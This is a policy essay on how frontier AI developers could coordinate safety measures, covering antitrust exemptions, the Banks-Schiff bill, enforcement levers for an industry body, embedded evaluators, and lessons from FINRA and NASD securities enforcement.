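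AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and for exemptions at the same time, Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported. The two requests are less inconsistent than he implies, because a company that expects regulation to take years could want permission to coordinate until it arrives. But an exemption would also suit a company that only wanted to keep out competitors, so it has to work without anyone knowing the companies' motives.

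Hovenkamp would build on existing law by having a properly run standards organization, with or without government members, write the standards. He argues that profit-seeking competitors cannot be trusted to choose the right amount of innovation, because slowing down would often be in their own interest, and that legislatures are too political and too slow to write the standards themselves. Such an organization would already have broad protection under the rule of reason.

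Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the Justice Department or the FTC. One mentioned a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought that developers had already shown they lack the right incentives, and preferred direct regulation. A third objected to weighing safety against competition at all, because *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it and accepting safety as a justification could let in many other social and economic goals. At least one panellist was open to an exemption as well as guidance. The answers are short and anonymous, so they are better evidence of specialists' opinions than of whether those opinions are correct.

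Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and would instead set conditions for safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Their suspicion is reasonable, given how much the largest developers could gain from an agreed pause. But it doesn't address the problem Meserole described, because lawyers who expect a lawsuit will block useful conversations as well as harmful ones.

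The Just Security article, whose writers work with the Law Reform Institute, a group that advised the sponsors of an exemption bill, argues the opposite. It concedes that existing law probably allows some sharing of information, but argues that engineers who find a dangerous flaw cannot wait while lawyers study the facts, and that agency guidance would not bind private plaintiffs or the states. It also accepts that coordinated delay could be illegal per se, and that public safety arguments do badly even under the rule of reason. This view of delay fits the case law better than the Chamber panel's confidence in existing principles does, though Hovenkamp seems right that companies can already do a good deal on common tests.

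### The Banks-Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July. The bill would let companies share information about listed risks and help each other deal with them. The listed risks include biological and cyber weapons, serious damage to infrastructure, loss of human control over an AI system, and theft of models by China and other named adversaries. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction.

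A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and, apart from an "insubstantial part", only for a security purpose. That would be hard for any developer that also gained commercially from a delay, as the leader in a market usually would. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase overall risk, for instance by giving a less careful foreign company time to catch up.

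The developers in the running example could use the exemption to agree that none of them would release a model before finishing its biological-risk tests. They could notify the department that the tests were meant to keep models from helping with biological weapons. The bill would remove an obstacle to making this agreement, but it would give the developers no way to punish one of them for breaking it.

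Under the bill, the department would receive notice of a joint delay, but the companies would not have to wait for an answer. The notice would also stay secret, so a small developer harmed by the delay might not know that it existed. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) presents price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts as outside the bill's protection, but the clause in the bill that rules them out applies only to sharing information and assistance, not to agreements on delay. The part on delay also does not clearly limit companies to restricting their own models, so cloud companies could argue that it let them jointly refuse to host someone else's. They would still have to prove that security was their only purpose. Congress could easily fix the gap by applying the clause that rules out boycotts to both parts.

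Google and the advocacy group Encode AI support the bill. Nine House members from both parties sponsored a companion bill, which was still in the Judiciary Committee in July, when the legislation tracker FastDemocracy (2026) last recorded an action. Senators also sought to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026). Congress does not appear to have enacted either proposal.

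The bill follows a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. The Justice Department and the FTC had announced in 2014 that antitrust law should not prevent such sharing, but many companies remained nervous, and Congress passed the law 20 months later. The law is a much better precedent for exempting warnings than for exempting delays, which it does not cover. It also shows that an exemption can be fragile, since its protections now run only until 11 December under a stopgap measure, and banks and utilities are asking Congress to extend them to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

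### Ways to gain comfort

Companies can get some antitrust protection without an exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. These routes differ mainly in whose lawsuits they stop and whether they could cover an agreement to delay.

| Route | What it protects against | Could it cover a joint delay? |
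|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | In practice, a suit by the Justice Department | Only if the department agreed, which seems unlikely |
| 1993 statute on joint research and production | The per se rule and triple damages | No |
| 2004 statute on standards organizations | The same, but for the organization and not its members | No |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Federal and state antitrust suits | Yes, if the government approved it |
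| Banks-Schiff bill | Federal antitrust suits and most state ones | Yes, after notice |

In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Both often take months, according to Just Security, though early in the Covid-19 pandemic the agencies promised to answer urgent health requests within a week of receiving the necessary information. A letter would suit SAFA's testing and certification plans because they will not change from day to day, but it would not stop a competitor or a subscriber from suing.

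General guidance would help too. The two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and by July they were working on a replacement, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). New guidelines could include examples from AI, such as a shared test for biological risks.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge joint ventures under the rule of reason, and limits plaintiffs to their actual losses if the venture notifies the agencies. The Act could cover a shared laboratory that develops tests, but not a pact to slow down, because it excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research. According to Just Security, engineers who need to talk urgently also rarely have time to set up a formal venture.

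A 2004 statute extended the same benefits to standards organizations, and would fit SAFA's work better. It requires openness, a balance of interests, fair procedure, appeals and consensus. A body run by three large developers might not meet those conditions, so SAFA would have a legal reason to give Cohere and open-weight developers a real say. A serious limit is that the statute does not cover the companies that take part. After a vote like the one on plastic conduit, the organization would owe only actual damages, but the companies that packed the meeting could still owe triple damages.

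Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies if there may be a direct threat to national defence. The attorney general has to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. Government officials take part in the meetings and keep records, and a company that follows the agreement gains a defence against antitrust suits. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. An AI agreement could cover joint delays without a new statute, which explains its appeal to Thomas. But it would depend on an administration that has described the companies' request as digging a moat, and a later president could end it.

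The 2004 statute and a business review letter would probably be enough for the work SAFA has announced. A joint pause of the kind Amodei wants would need a defence agreement or an act of Congress.

None of these American protections would apply in Europe, where the members also sell their models. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Under its guidelines, the Commission looks favourably on a standard if anyone can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, companies remain free to ignore the standard, and outsiders can get access to it on fair terms. Members would not be free to ignore a compulsory SAFA rule, so it would need a fuller defence. Companies can justify a restriction by showing that it improves products, gives consumers a fair share of the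 benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition. They have little hope of doing so if they agree to hold back safety technology. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the agreement.

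## How a body without a statute could bind its members

Suppose SAFA adopts the biological-risk testing rule, and a member decides to launch with half the tests done. SAFA can enforce the membership contract, but it cannot shut the company out of the industry. Beyond the contract, it can only hope that customers, insurers or governments make breaking the rule expensive.

### What a court would enforce

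American courts generally treat an association's rules as a contract with its members and are reluctant to second-guess decisions that the rules allow. The best precedent for a private veto over a business decision comes from baseball. In 1976 Charles Finley, the owner of the Oakland Athletics, sold three star players to Boston and New York for $3.5 million. Commissioner Bowie Kuhn cancelled the sales as bad for the game, although no rule forbade them. In *Charles O. Finley & Co. v. Kuhn* (1978), the Seventh Circuit upheld his decision because the clubs had given the commissioner that power and had agreed not to challenge his decisions in court. The judges said they would still step in if an association broke the law or its own rules, or denied a member basic fairness.

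SAFA's members could sign a similar agreement that let SAFA's staff postpone a release. But a developer that quits SAFA can still sell its models, whereas a baseball club that quits its league has nobody to play against.

Courts demand more procedure when an association controls access to a livelihood. California, where all three of SAFA's founders are based, has gone furthest. In *Pinsker v. Pacific Coast Society of Orthodontists* (1974), its Supreme Court held that a professional society had to tell an applicant why it was rejecting him and let him respond. In *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life* (2000), the court extended this protection to a doctor whom an insurer had dropped from its lists. The insurer's contract let it drop him without giving a reason, but the court held that the clause could not take away his right to fair procedure. The right applies only if the exclusion seriously damages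 someone's ability to work, so SAFA would owe its members more procedure as its certificates became more valuable. A judge might have less sympathy for a company the size of Google than for a doctor. The written reasons and independent appeals that would protect SAFA in an antitrust case would also mostly satisfy the fair procedure requirement, and need not take more than a few weeks.

Large fines are harder to defend. Under ordinary contract law, parties can agree in advance on damages for a breach, but a court will not enforce a sum meant to punish. California's Supreme Court held in *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan* (1998) that the sum must bear a reasonable relationship to the harm the parties could have expected when they signed. If a developer releases a model before it finishes testing, SAFA loses little, and the public, which bears most of the risk, is not a party to the contract. The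 other members may lose sales while they finish their own tests. The contract could estimate those losses and make the offender pay them, but antitrust lawyers would object to a clause that compensates companies for having faced competition.

Some associations have found it easier to enforce fines. In *NLRB v. Allis-Chalmers* (1967), the Supreme Court allowed a union to sue members to collect fines for crossing a picket line. Those fines were between $20 and $100, but a judge would scrutinize a $500 million fine much more closely. English courts are more willing to enforce large sums. In *ParkingEye v. Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court enforced an £85 charge on a driver who had overstayed in a free car park. The operator had suffered no direct loss, but it had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available. SAFA could choose English law for its contract, though an American court might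 refuse to apply it if the result was contrary to local policy.

Arbitration would probably help more. The Supreme Court held in *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008) that federal courts reviewing an award under the Federal Arbitration Act may set it aside only on a few grounds, such as fraud. An arbitrator's mistake about the law of penalties is generally not one of them. SAFA would need independent arbitrators, since a member could claim that a panel of SAFA's own staff was biased.

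To get a court order stopping a company from releasing a model, SAFA would have to show that money could not repair the harm and that the order would serve the public interest. The loss would be hard to measure, which is a problem when SAFA wants a fine but helps when it wants an order. In *Walgreen v. Sara Creek* (1992), a landlord had promised not to let space in a Milwaukee shopping mall to a second pharmacy. The Seventh Circuit upheld an order to keep the promise, partly because years of lost sales would be hard to calculate. California law complicates matters because it restricts contracts that stop people from doing business. Under *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), judges apply a version of the rule of reason to such contracts when both parties are companies.

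A judge might well enforce a developer's promise to complete a list of named tests, since the order would last only a few weeks and have a clear end. A promise to wait until a model was "safe" would be much harder to enforce. SAFA would also have to learn of the launch in time to seek an order, especially if the developer planned to publish the model's weights.

These measures fail if a member can resign first. In *NLRB v. Textile Workers* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a union could not fine employees for returning to work after they had resigned from the union during a strike. That decision rests on labour law, and companies have more freedom to agree on exit terms. SAFA's contract should require several months' notice of resignation and keep the testing rule in force until the notice expires.

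### Pressure from outside

The president and federal agencies can set conditions on government purchases, and they already do. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's principles of political neutrality. The order also told them to write contracts that charge a supplier for removing its model if an agency cancels because the supplier broke the terms. Agencies could use similar clauses to require safety tests. None appears to require a certificate from an industry body, however, and a later president could quickly drop such a condition.

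Insurers decide which risks they cover. They often belong to standards organizations, as Hovenkamp notes, so they would have a natural place in SAFA. For now, they are more inclined to avoid AI than to regulate it. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. Such an exclusion gives developers no reason to test their models, because it applies whether or not a model has been tested. Insurers also have very little loss history for pricing a catastrophe, and a company as rich as Google can do without coverage.

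Withholding computing power could be a stronger way to enforce the body's rules. The large cloud companies control that power, along with Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips. The cloud companies' terms of service let them suspend customers, but none appears to require independent safety testing as a condition of training a frontier model. Nvidia signed September's Joint Commitment, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the document makes "every company" responsible for its own technology, so Nvidia has no duty under it to police its customers. The cloud companies also have a financial interest in some of these developers, since Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. A joint refusal to serve untested developers would run into antitrust limits on boycotts, and it wouldn't stop a developer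 that owns its data centres.

Customers could demand a certificate without anyone's permission. Visa and Mastercard already require merchants that accept their cards to meet a private data-security standard. Some business customers ask AI suppliers for certification under ISO 42001, an international standard from 2023, but that certification covers how a company manages AI and does not show that a particular model passed a test. A bank has good reason to ask whether a model will leak its clients' data, but much less reason to pay extra for a model that won't help a stranger make a pathogen.

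Liability for false statements is the most developed of these levers. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over false claims that affected a share price. After an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, investors accused Massey Energy of misleading them about its safety record, and the case settled for $265 million. But companies usually aren't liable for vague promises. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the Second Circuit dismissed a suit over a health insurer's general statements about its commitment to integrity because no reasonable investor would have relied on them. SAFA could therefore make its members easier to sue by having them publish, for each release, a signed list of the tests they had finished.

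California's 2025 law on frontier AI forbids the largest developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and it lets the state's attorney general seek a penalty from a developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework. If a member copied SAFA's testing rule into its framework, the state could enforce the rule even though no statute mentions SAFA. The maximum penalty is only $1 million per violation, and a developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. Congress could also end this enforcement by overriding state AI laws.

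### Evaluators inside the companies

All of these levers depend on somebody noticing a breach. In September, Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and Altman matched the pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from the non-profit METR had begun to receive that access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

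*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the terms in more detail. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, its models' architecture, because METR also works with competitors. The six people from METR work under an enforceable contract and separately from the rest of the organization. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access, and those at the lowest of its three access levels need the company's approval to publish.

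On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Two of them published their conditions in enough detail to compare with Anthropic's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Who may publish | METR, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo Research, in two reports | Transluce, but nothing about models OpenAI uses only internally |
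| What the company may have removed | Information in preset categories, and Anthropic decides what falls into them | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor may say about it | How much it saw, and whether a removal was justified | How removals affect its conclusions | Whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

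OpenAI's terms are tighter. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. Its unredacted report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes.

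Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the programme fell short of Altman's pledge, and Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Access to the messages matters for enforcement because a decision to skip half a test suite is more likely to appear in a chat between managers than in a safety document.

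The right to publish has already proved limited in practice. In November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment, not just information in the preset categories it had described three weeks earlier. A House of Commons committee then asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the full report because the omitted information could help other developers speed up. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

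METR was free to reveal that Anthropic had cut the evidence, which still has some value because readers know how far they are relying on METR's word. This is an improvement on METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which the participating developers approved what non-public information could appear.

Neither company appears to have published the terms on which it could end an agreement early. Before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had, and criticized METR's social ties to AI companies' staff. The contract may give METR more protection than Gyges assumed. But Anthropic describes the arrangement as voluntary, and OpenAI could decline to renew its pilots when they end.

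Funding is another weakness. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the companies they evaluate, yet it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work. It would prefer a pooled or public fund, but none exists. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. The company set 15 December as its target for a proposal on how governments could support evaluators.

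With the half-tested model, METR's team at Anthropic would have a good chance of noticing the problem and could probably say so publicly. Transluce might notice it too at OpenAI but could publish nothing about the model until after its release, when the warning would be least useful. Neither could stop the launch or impose a fine. SAFA could improve on this by signing the evaluators' contracts itself, so that no member could dismiss them on its own, and by having them send unredacted findings to a few SAFA staff.

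### What penalty would be enough

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if breaking it costs more than it earns. In symbols, it complies when

p × F + V > G

where p is the chance that the body detects the breach and punishes it, F is the penalty, V is the value of staying a member and G is the gain from breaking the rule. V might include the right to use SAFA's certificate, access to shared tests and a better reputation with customers.

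The figures below are invented. Suppose a developer would earn an extra $500 million by launching before it finished its biological-risk tests. The table gives the penalty that would exactly cancel that gain, so SAFA would need a slightly larger one to deter the early launch.

| Chance of detection and punishment | Penalty if membership is worth nothing | Penalty if membership is worth $200 million |
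|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 billion | $3 billion |
| 25% | $2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 50% | $1 billion | $600 million |
| 90% | $556 million | $333 million |

The last column understates the penalty SAFA would need, because it assumes that a company that breaks the rule always loses its membership. A company that isn't caught would stay a member. If the company lost the $200 million only when caught, the penalty needed at a 25% chance of being caught would be $1.8 billion instead of $1.2 billion.

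These sums are far larger than a court would be likely to enforce as agreed damages. Suppose a breach would cost the other members $400 million in sales, and a judge accepted a penalty of that size but no more. With membership worth $200 million, SAFA would have to catch and punish three out of every four breaches. It might manage that for skipped tests, since a release is public and an evaluator can count the tests. It would catch far fewer breaches by a developer that ran every test carelessly, or that used a risky model only inside the company.

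Deterrence also weakens if members forgive the breaches that evaluators catch. If evaluators caught 90% of breaches but SAFA punished only a third of those, a breach would have a 30% chance of being punished, and the penalty needed to deter it would rise from $333 million to $1 billion. Embedded evaluators can improve the detection rate, but the share of detected breaches that SAFA punishes depends on who makes the decision, which is another reason to give it to independent staff and arbitrators.

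If a developer can leave freely, the penalty won't deter it, even at $5 billion. The developer can resign the day before its launch and owe nothing. It gains $500 million from the launch and gives up only the $200 million that membership was worth, so it ends up $300 million ahead. SAFA would have to make membership worth more than $500 million, or make leaving slower. If the $500 million comes from reaching customers two months before anyone else, a notice period that required the developer to obey the rule for another six months would leave it little to gain by resigning. SAFA could also hold a large deposit from each member so that it wouldn't have to collect a fine, though a court could still order it to return a deposit that it kept as a punishment.

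### A rival that never joins

A company outside SAFA can also raise the penalty needed to bind its members. Suppose Meta stayed out and released an untested model, and a member stood to lose so many customers by waiting that its gain from breaking the rule rose to $800 million. With a 50% chance of detection and punishment, and membership still worth $200 million, the penalty needed to deter that member would double from $600 million to $1.2 billion. Membership would probably lose value too, since customers who were happy with the untested model would stop asking for certificates.

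SAFA could suspend the rule whenever an outsider released a comparable model without testing it. OpenAI's safety framework has included a similar exception since April 2025, allowing the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The exception would make it easier for companies to stay in SAFA, but the least careful outsider could then cause the rule to be suspended for every member.

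Outside pressure is more useful here than the contract. A government or a bank can refuse to buy an untested model from anyone, and California can penalize a large developer for a false safety statement whether or not the developer belongs to SAFA. Such pressure would have less effect on a Chinese model such as Kimi K3. The federal government might not buy it, but if its weights were open, other customers could download it without asking an insurer, a cloud company or SAFA.

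## What the securities enforcement record shows

Brokers cannot escape FINRA's rules by resigning and staying in business, as SAFA's members could, so the securities industry is the best place to see what compulsory membership achieves. FINRA and its predecessor, NASD, have disciplined thousands of individuals since 1939, but in several cases industry regulators were slow to act against some of the most powerful firms.

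### Penalties in recent years

In 2025 FINRA barred 187 people from the industry and expelled one firm, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people, so it barred roughly one person in 3,400. The figures below for earlier years come from FINRA's *Key Statistics*.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
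| New disciplinary actions | 808 | 782 | 743 | 610 | 730 | – |
| Fines and repaid profits (millions) | $60.7 | $97.9 | $64.4 | $103.2 | $75.6 | – |
| Restitution to customers (millions) | $25.2 | $47.0 | $26.2 | $7.5 | $24.0 | $17.1 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Firms suspended | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| People barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 | 187 |
| People suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 | 235 |

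The table omits fines for 2025 because FINRA's accounts measure them differently. By that measure, they rose from $66.0 million in 2024 to $77.6 million in 2025 because FINRA fined two Robinhood companies $26 million for poor supervision and for breaking anti-money-laundering rules. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland calculated that fines would have fallen by 15% without that case, according to Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*. The firm also counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 in 2024, though its counts run lower than FINRA's own.

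Suspensions of individuals have fallen by more than a third since 2020. Brokers may be behaving better, or FINRA may have become more lenient, and the figures alone aren't enough to tell which. FINRA also had about 500 fewer employees at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, and it has been dealing with more problems informally. Under one programme it alerts firms to suspicious patterns in their trading so that they can fix the cause, and FINRA (2026) counted 602 alerts resolved this way in 2025. An AI body could find it just as hard to prove its worth. If it fined nobody for releasing a half-tested model, outsiders would need to know how many such models its members had released to judge whether it was working.

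Small brokerage firms would face most of FINRA's cases even if it treated all firms alike, because they made up 2,832 of the 3,184 firms it counted in 2025. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire as actions against firms* (2026) reported that small-firm executives have long complained that FINRA picks on them because they cannot afford to fight back. Large firms do find its fines easier to bear. The $26 million fine on Robinhood was less than 1% of its parent company's 2024 revenue, and FINRA had already fined Robinhood a record $57 million in 2021. Even that record is far below the $500 million that a developer gained from an early launch in the earlier example.

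### Unpaid fines and awards

The best figures on unpaid fines are old and come from GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *SEC and CFTC Fines Follow-Up* (2003) found that NASD had collected only 24% of the value of its fines from 1992 to 1996. From 1997 to 2002, NASD collected 95% in cases where it had stopped trying to collect, and 66% when open cases were included.

Much of the improvement came from NASD's decision in October 1999 to stop routinely fining people it had also barred, who had little reason to pay. NASD's figures also left out about $137 million in fines that would fall due only if the offender returned to the industry. Counting those would lower its rate from 66% to about 40%. The SEC's rate for open and closed cases was also about 40%, although one unpaid fine of $123 million had lowered it. The SEC collected 55% of the penalties it set over the five years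 to 2018, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Some Securities Fraudsters Escape Paying SEC Fines*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. FINRA does not appear to publish a current rate, and since *Fiero* it has not been able to sue to collect its fines.

The New York Stock Exchange collected nearly all of its fines between 1997 and 2002. Exchanges could sell a member's seat (its right to trade there) to cover what the member owed. A deposit like the one suggested for SAFA would give an AI body similar security. Most frontier developers could easily afford any fine FINRA has imposed, so the deposit would matter mainly when a developer disputed a fine or tried to leave.

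Customers also struggle to collect from brokers. Most disputes between them go to FINRA arbitration, and about 70% of the cases that closed in 2024 settled. Arbitrators awarded damages to customers in 61 other cases, and FINRA reports that brokers left 15 of those awards unpaid. The unpaid awards totaled $22 million of the $59 million awarded, or 37%, and one award of $13.5 million made up more than half of the unpaid total. In 1998, nearly 80% of the money awarded went unpaid, according to a GAO estimate quoted in *FINRA Arbitration’s Persistent Unpaid Award Problem* (2021), a report by PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors.

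FINRA suspends brokers who do not pay awards against them, but most unpaid awards are against people and firms that are no longer active members. Some have gone bankrupt, and others work in parts of finance that do not require FINRA's permission. Like Fiero, they have little to lose from exclusion, and so could a small AI developer facing ruinous claims after a disaster.

### Repeat offenders

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, followed about 1.2 million people registered with FINRA between 2005 and 2015. They counted six of the 23 kinds of event listed in advisers' public records as misconduct, including regulatory offences and disputes resolved in the customer's favour. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and between a quarter and a third of those were repeat offenders. An adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average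 adviser to commit new misconduct. The difference remained when they compared advisers at the same firm in the same place and year.

About half of financial advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did found another in the industry within a year, typically at firms that already employed more past offenders. More than one in seven advisers at Oppenheimer had a misconduct record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA.

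FINRA therefore lets many people stay in the industry who later harm customers again. The study cannot show how much more harm there would be without FINRA, because there was no comparable group of unregulated brokers and the records omit misconduct that nobody reported. The patterns were similar among investment advisers registered with the SEC, so they may have little to do with self-regulation. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared FINRA's effect on misconduct directly with the SEC's.

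The public records are also incomplete, because a broker can ask arbitrators to erase a customer's complaint. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob studied such requests from 2007 to 2016 in *Deleting Misconduct* (2021). Brokers who had succeeded in erasing a complaint were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. This casts doubt on the arbitrators' decisions, since many of the erased complaints would have been useful warnings. Brokers with complaints against them were probably riskier than average to begin with, so the finding does not show that erasing a complaint made a broker behave worse. In 2023 FINRA tightened the process, and many requests now need the unanimous approval of three specially trained arbitrators.

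Stricter rules can also push offenders beyond a regulator's reach. In 2018 and 2019 FINRA proposed rules making it harder for firms to employ brokers with records of serious misconduct, and it adopted them in 2021. *Regulatory Leakage Among Financial Advisors* (2023) compared the brokers these rules targeted with similar colleagues at the same firms. Thousands of high-risk brokers left FINRA's jurisdiction after the proposals, but 98% of them were still registered to sell insurance, under state regulators who often watched them less closely. A man FINRA barred in 2008 for sending clients false account statements still held five kinds of Florida insurance licence in 2022.

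This is better evidence of deterrence than a count of penalties, because the study had a comparison group and the targeted brokers changed their behavior. But the change was a move to a different regulator, and they may not have treated customers any differently. An executive barred by an AI body could likewise move to a company just below the membership threshold, and a developer could move risky work into a part of its business outside the rules.

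### The Nasdaq dealers

Two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, uncovered the worst failure of NASD's supervision by studying public price data. In the early 1990s, dealers on NASD's own market, Nasdaq, quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. Each dealer offered to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and kept the difference, called the spread. Christie and Schultz found that in 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, dealers almost never quoted an odd number of eighths. Avoiding odd eighths made the smallest possible spread 25 cents instead of 12.5 cents. The extra eighth came to $125 on 1,000 shares.

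Newspapers reported the finding in May 1994, and the spreads on several well-known stocks, including Microsoft, fell by nearly half almost at once. The Justice Department and the SEC investigated, and in August 1996 the SEC reported that dealers had followed a pricing convention and pressured those who broke it. NASD had known of the convention for years without taking adequate action, and the SEC blamed the dealers' influence over the organization for much of its weak enforcement.

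NASD accepted a censure and agreed to spend $100 million more on enforcement over five years. It gave independent members a majority on its board, and it had already moved regulation into a subsidiary separate from the market. The SEC changed the trading rules so that customers' orders could compete with dealers' quotes. More than 30 dealers paid about $1 billion to settle a private antitrust suit.

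This case counts against Thomas's expectation that an AI body will enforce its rules because some member will always gain when it punishes a rival. Nasdaq's dealers were rivals, but they all gained from wide spreads, so they had no reason to complain about one another. Similarly, if every frontier developer wanted to skip the slowest biological-risk tests, none would report the others. Outsiders caught the dealers only because the prices were public. An AI body could help outsiders catch violations by publishing which tests each developer had finished and when, while keeping the dangerous results secret.

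### The New York Stock Exchange specialists

In the early 2000s, only seven firms, called specialists, ran the auctions on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, which also regulated them. When a buyer and a seller were both ready to trade, the specialist was supposed to match them. Instead, specialists sometimes bought from the seller and resold to the buyer at a higher price, or traded for themselves ahead of a customer.

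The exchange opened an investigation in 2003, and the SEC investigated too. All seven firms settled in 2004 for a total of about $247 million. In 2005 the SEC found that the exchange had failed to police the specialists properly from 1999 to 2003, and put the cost to customers at more than $158 million. The SEC had already censured the exchange in 1999 for failing to control another group of traders on its floor.

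After a separate scandal over its chairman's pay, the exchange had replaced its board with independent directors in late 2003 and made its head of regulation report to them. In the 2005 settlement, it also agreed to pay for regular outside audits of its regulatory work. The specialists resemble frontier developers more closely than any other group that securities SROs have policed, because there were few of them and the exchange depended on them every day.

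### Madoff and Stanford

FINRA missed signs of two large frauds. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, confessed in December 2008 to inventing the returns he reported to investors. Two months later the SEC accused Allen Stanford of running a $7 billion fraud built on certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua. FINRA's board appointed a committee under Charles Bowsher, a former head of the GAO, to find out what had gone wrong.

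The committee reported in 2009 that at least five sources had given FINRA credible warnings about Stanford between 2003 and 2005. Staff had doubted whether the certificates were securities they had the power to investigate. FINRA eventually fined Stanford's brokerage firm $10,000 over misleading sales literature. Madoff's fraud took place in his investment advisory business, which was outside FINRA's authority, but FINRA's examiners regularly visited his brokerage firm and came across facts they should have pursued.

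FINRA set up an office to detect fraud and improved its examiners' training. The committee also wanted FINRA to have authority over investment advisers, which Congress has never granted. Direct government supervision had done no better. The SEC's inspector general found that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff over 16 years, and that its staff in Texas had suspected Stanford since 1997.

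Thomas's audits would avoid part of this problem because they would also cover internal use. Examiners would also need to verify what developers tell them. Madoff's records looked convincing until someone tried to confirm the trades with other parties. If a developer's files showed that it had finished its biological-risk tests, examiners should rerun a few.

### FINRA's defence

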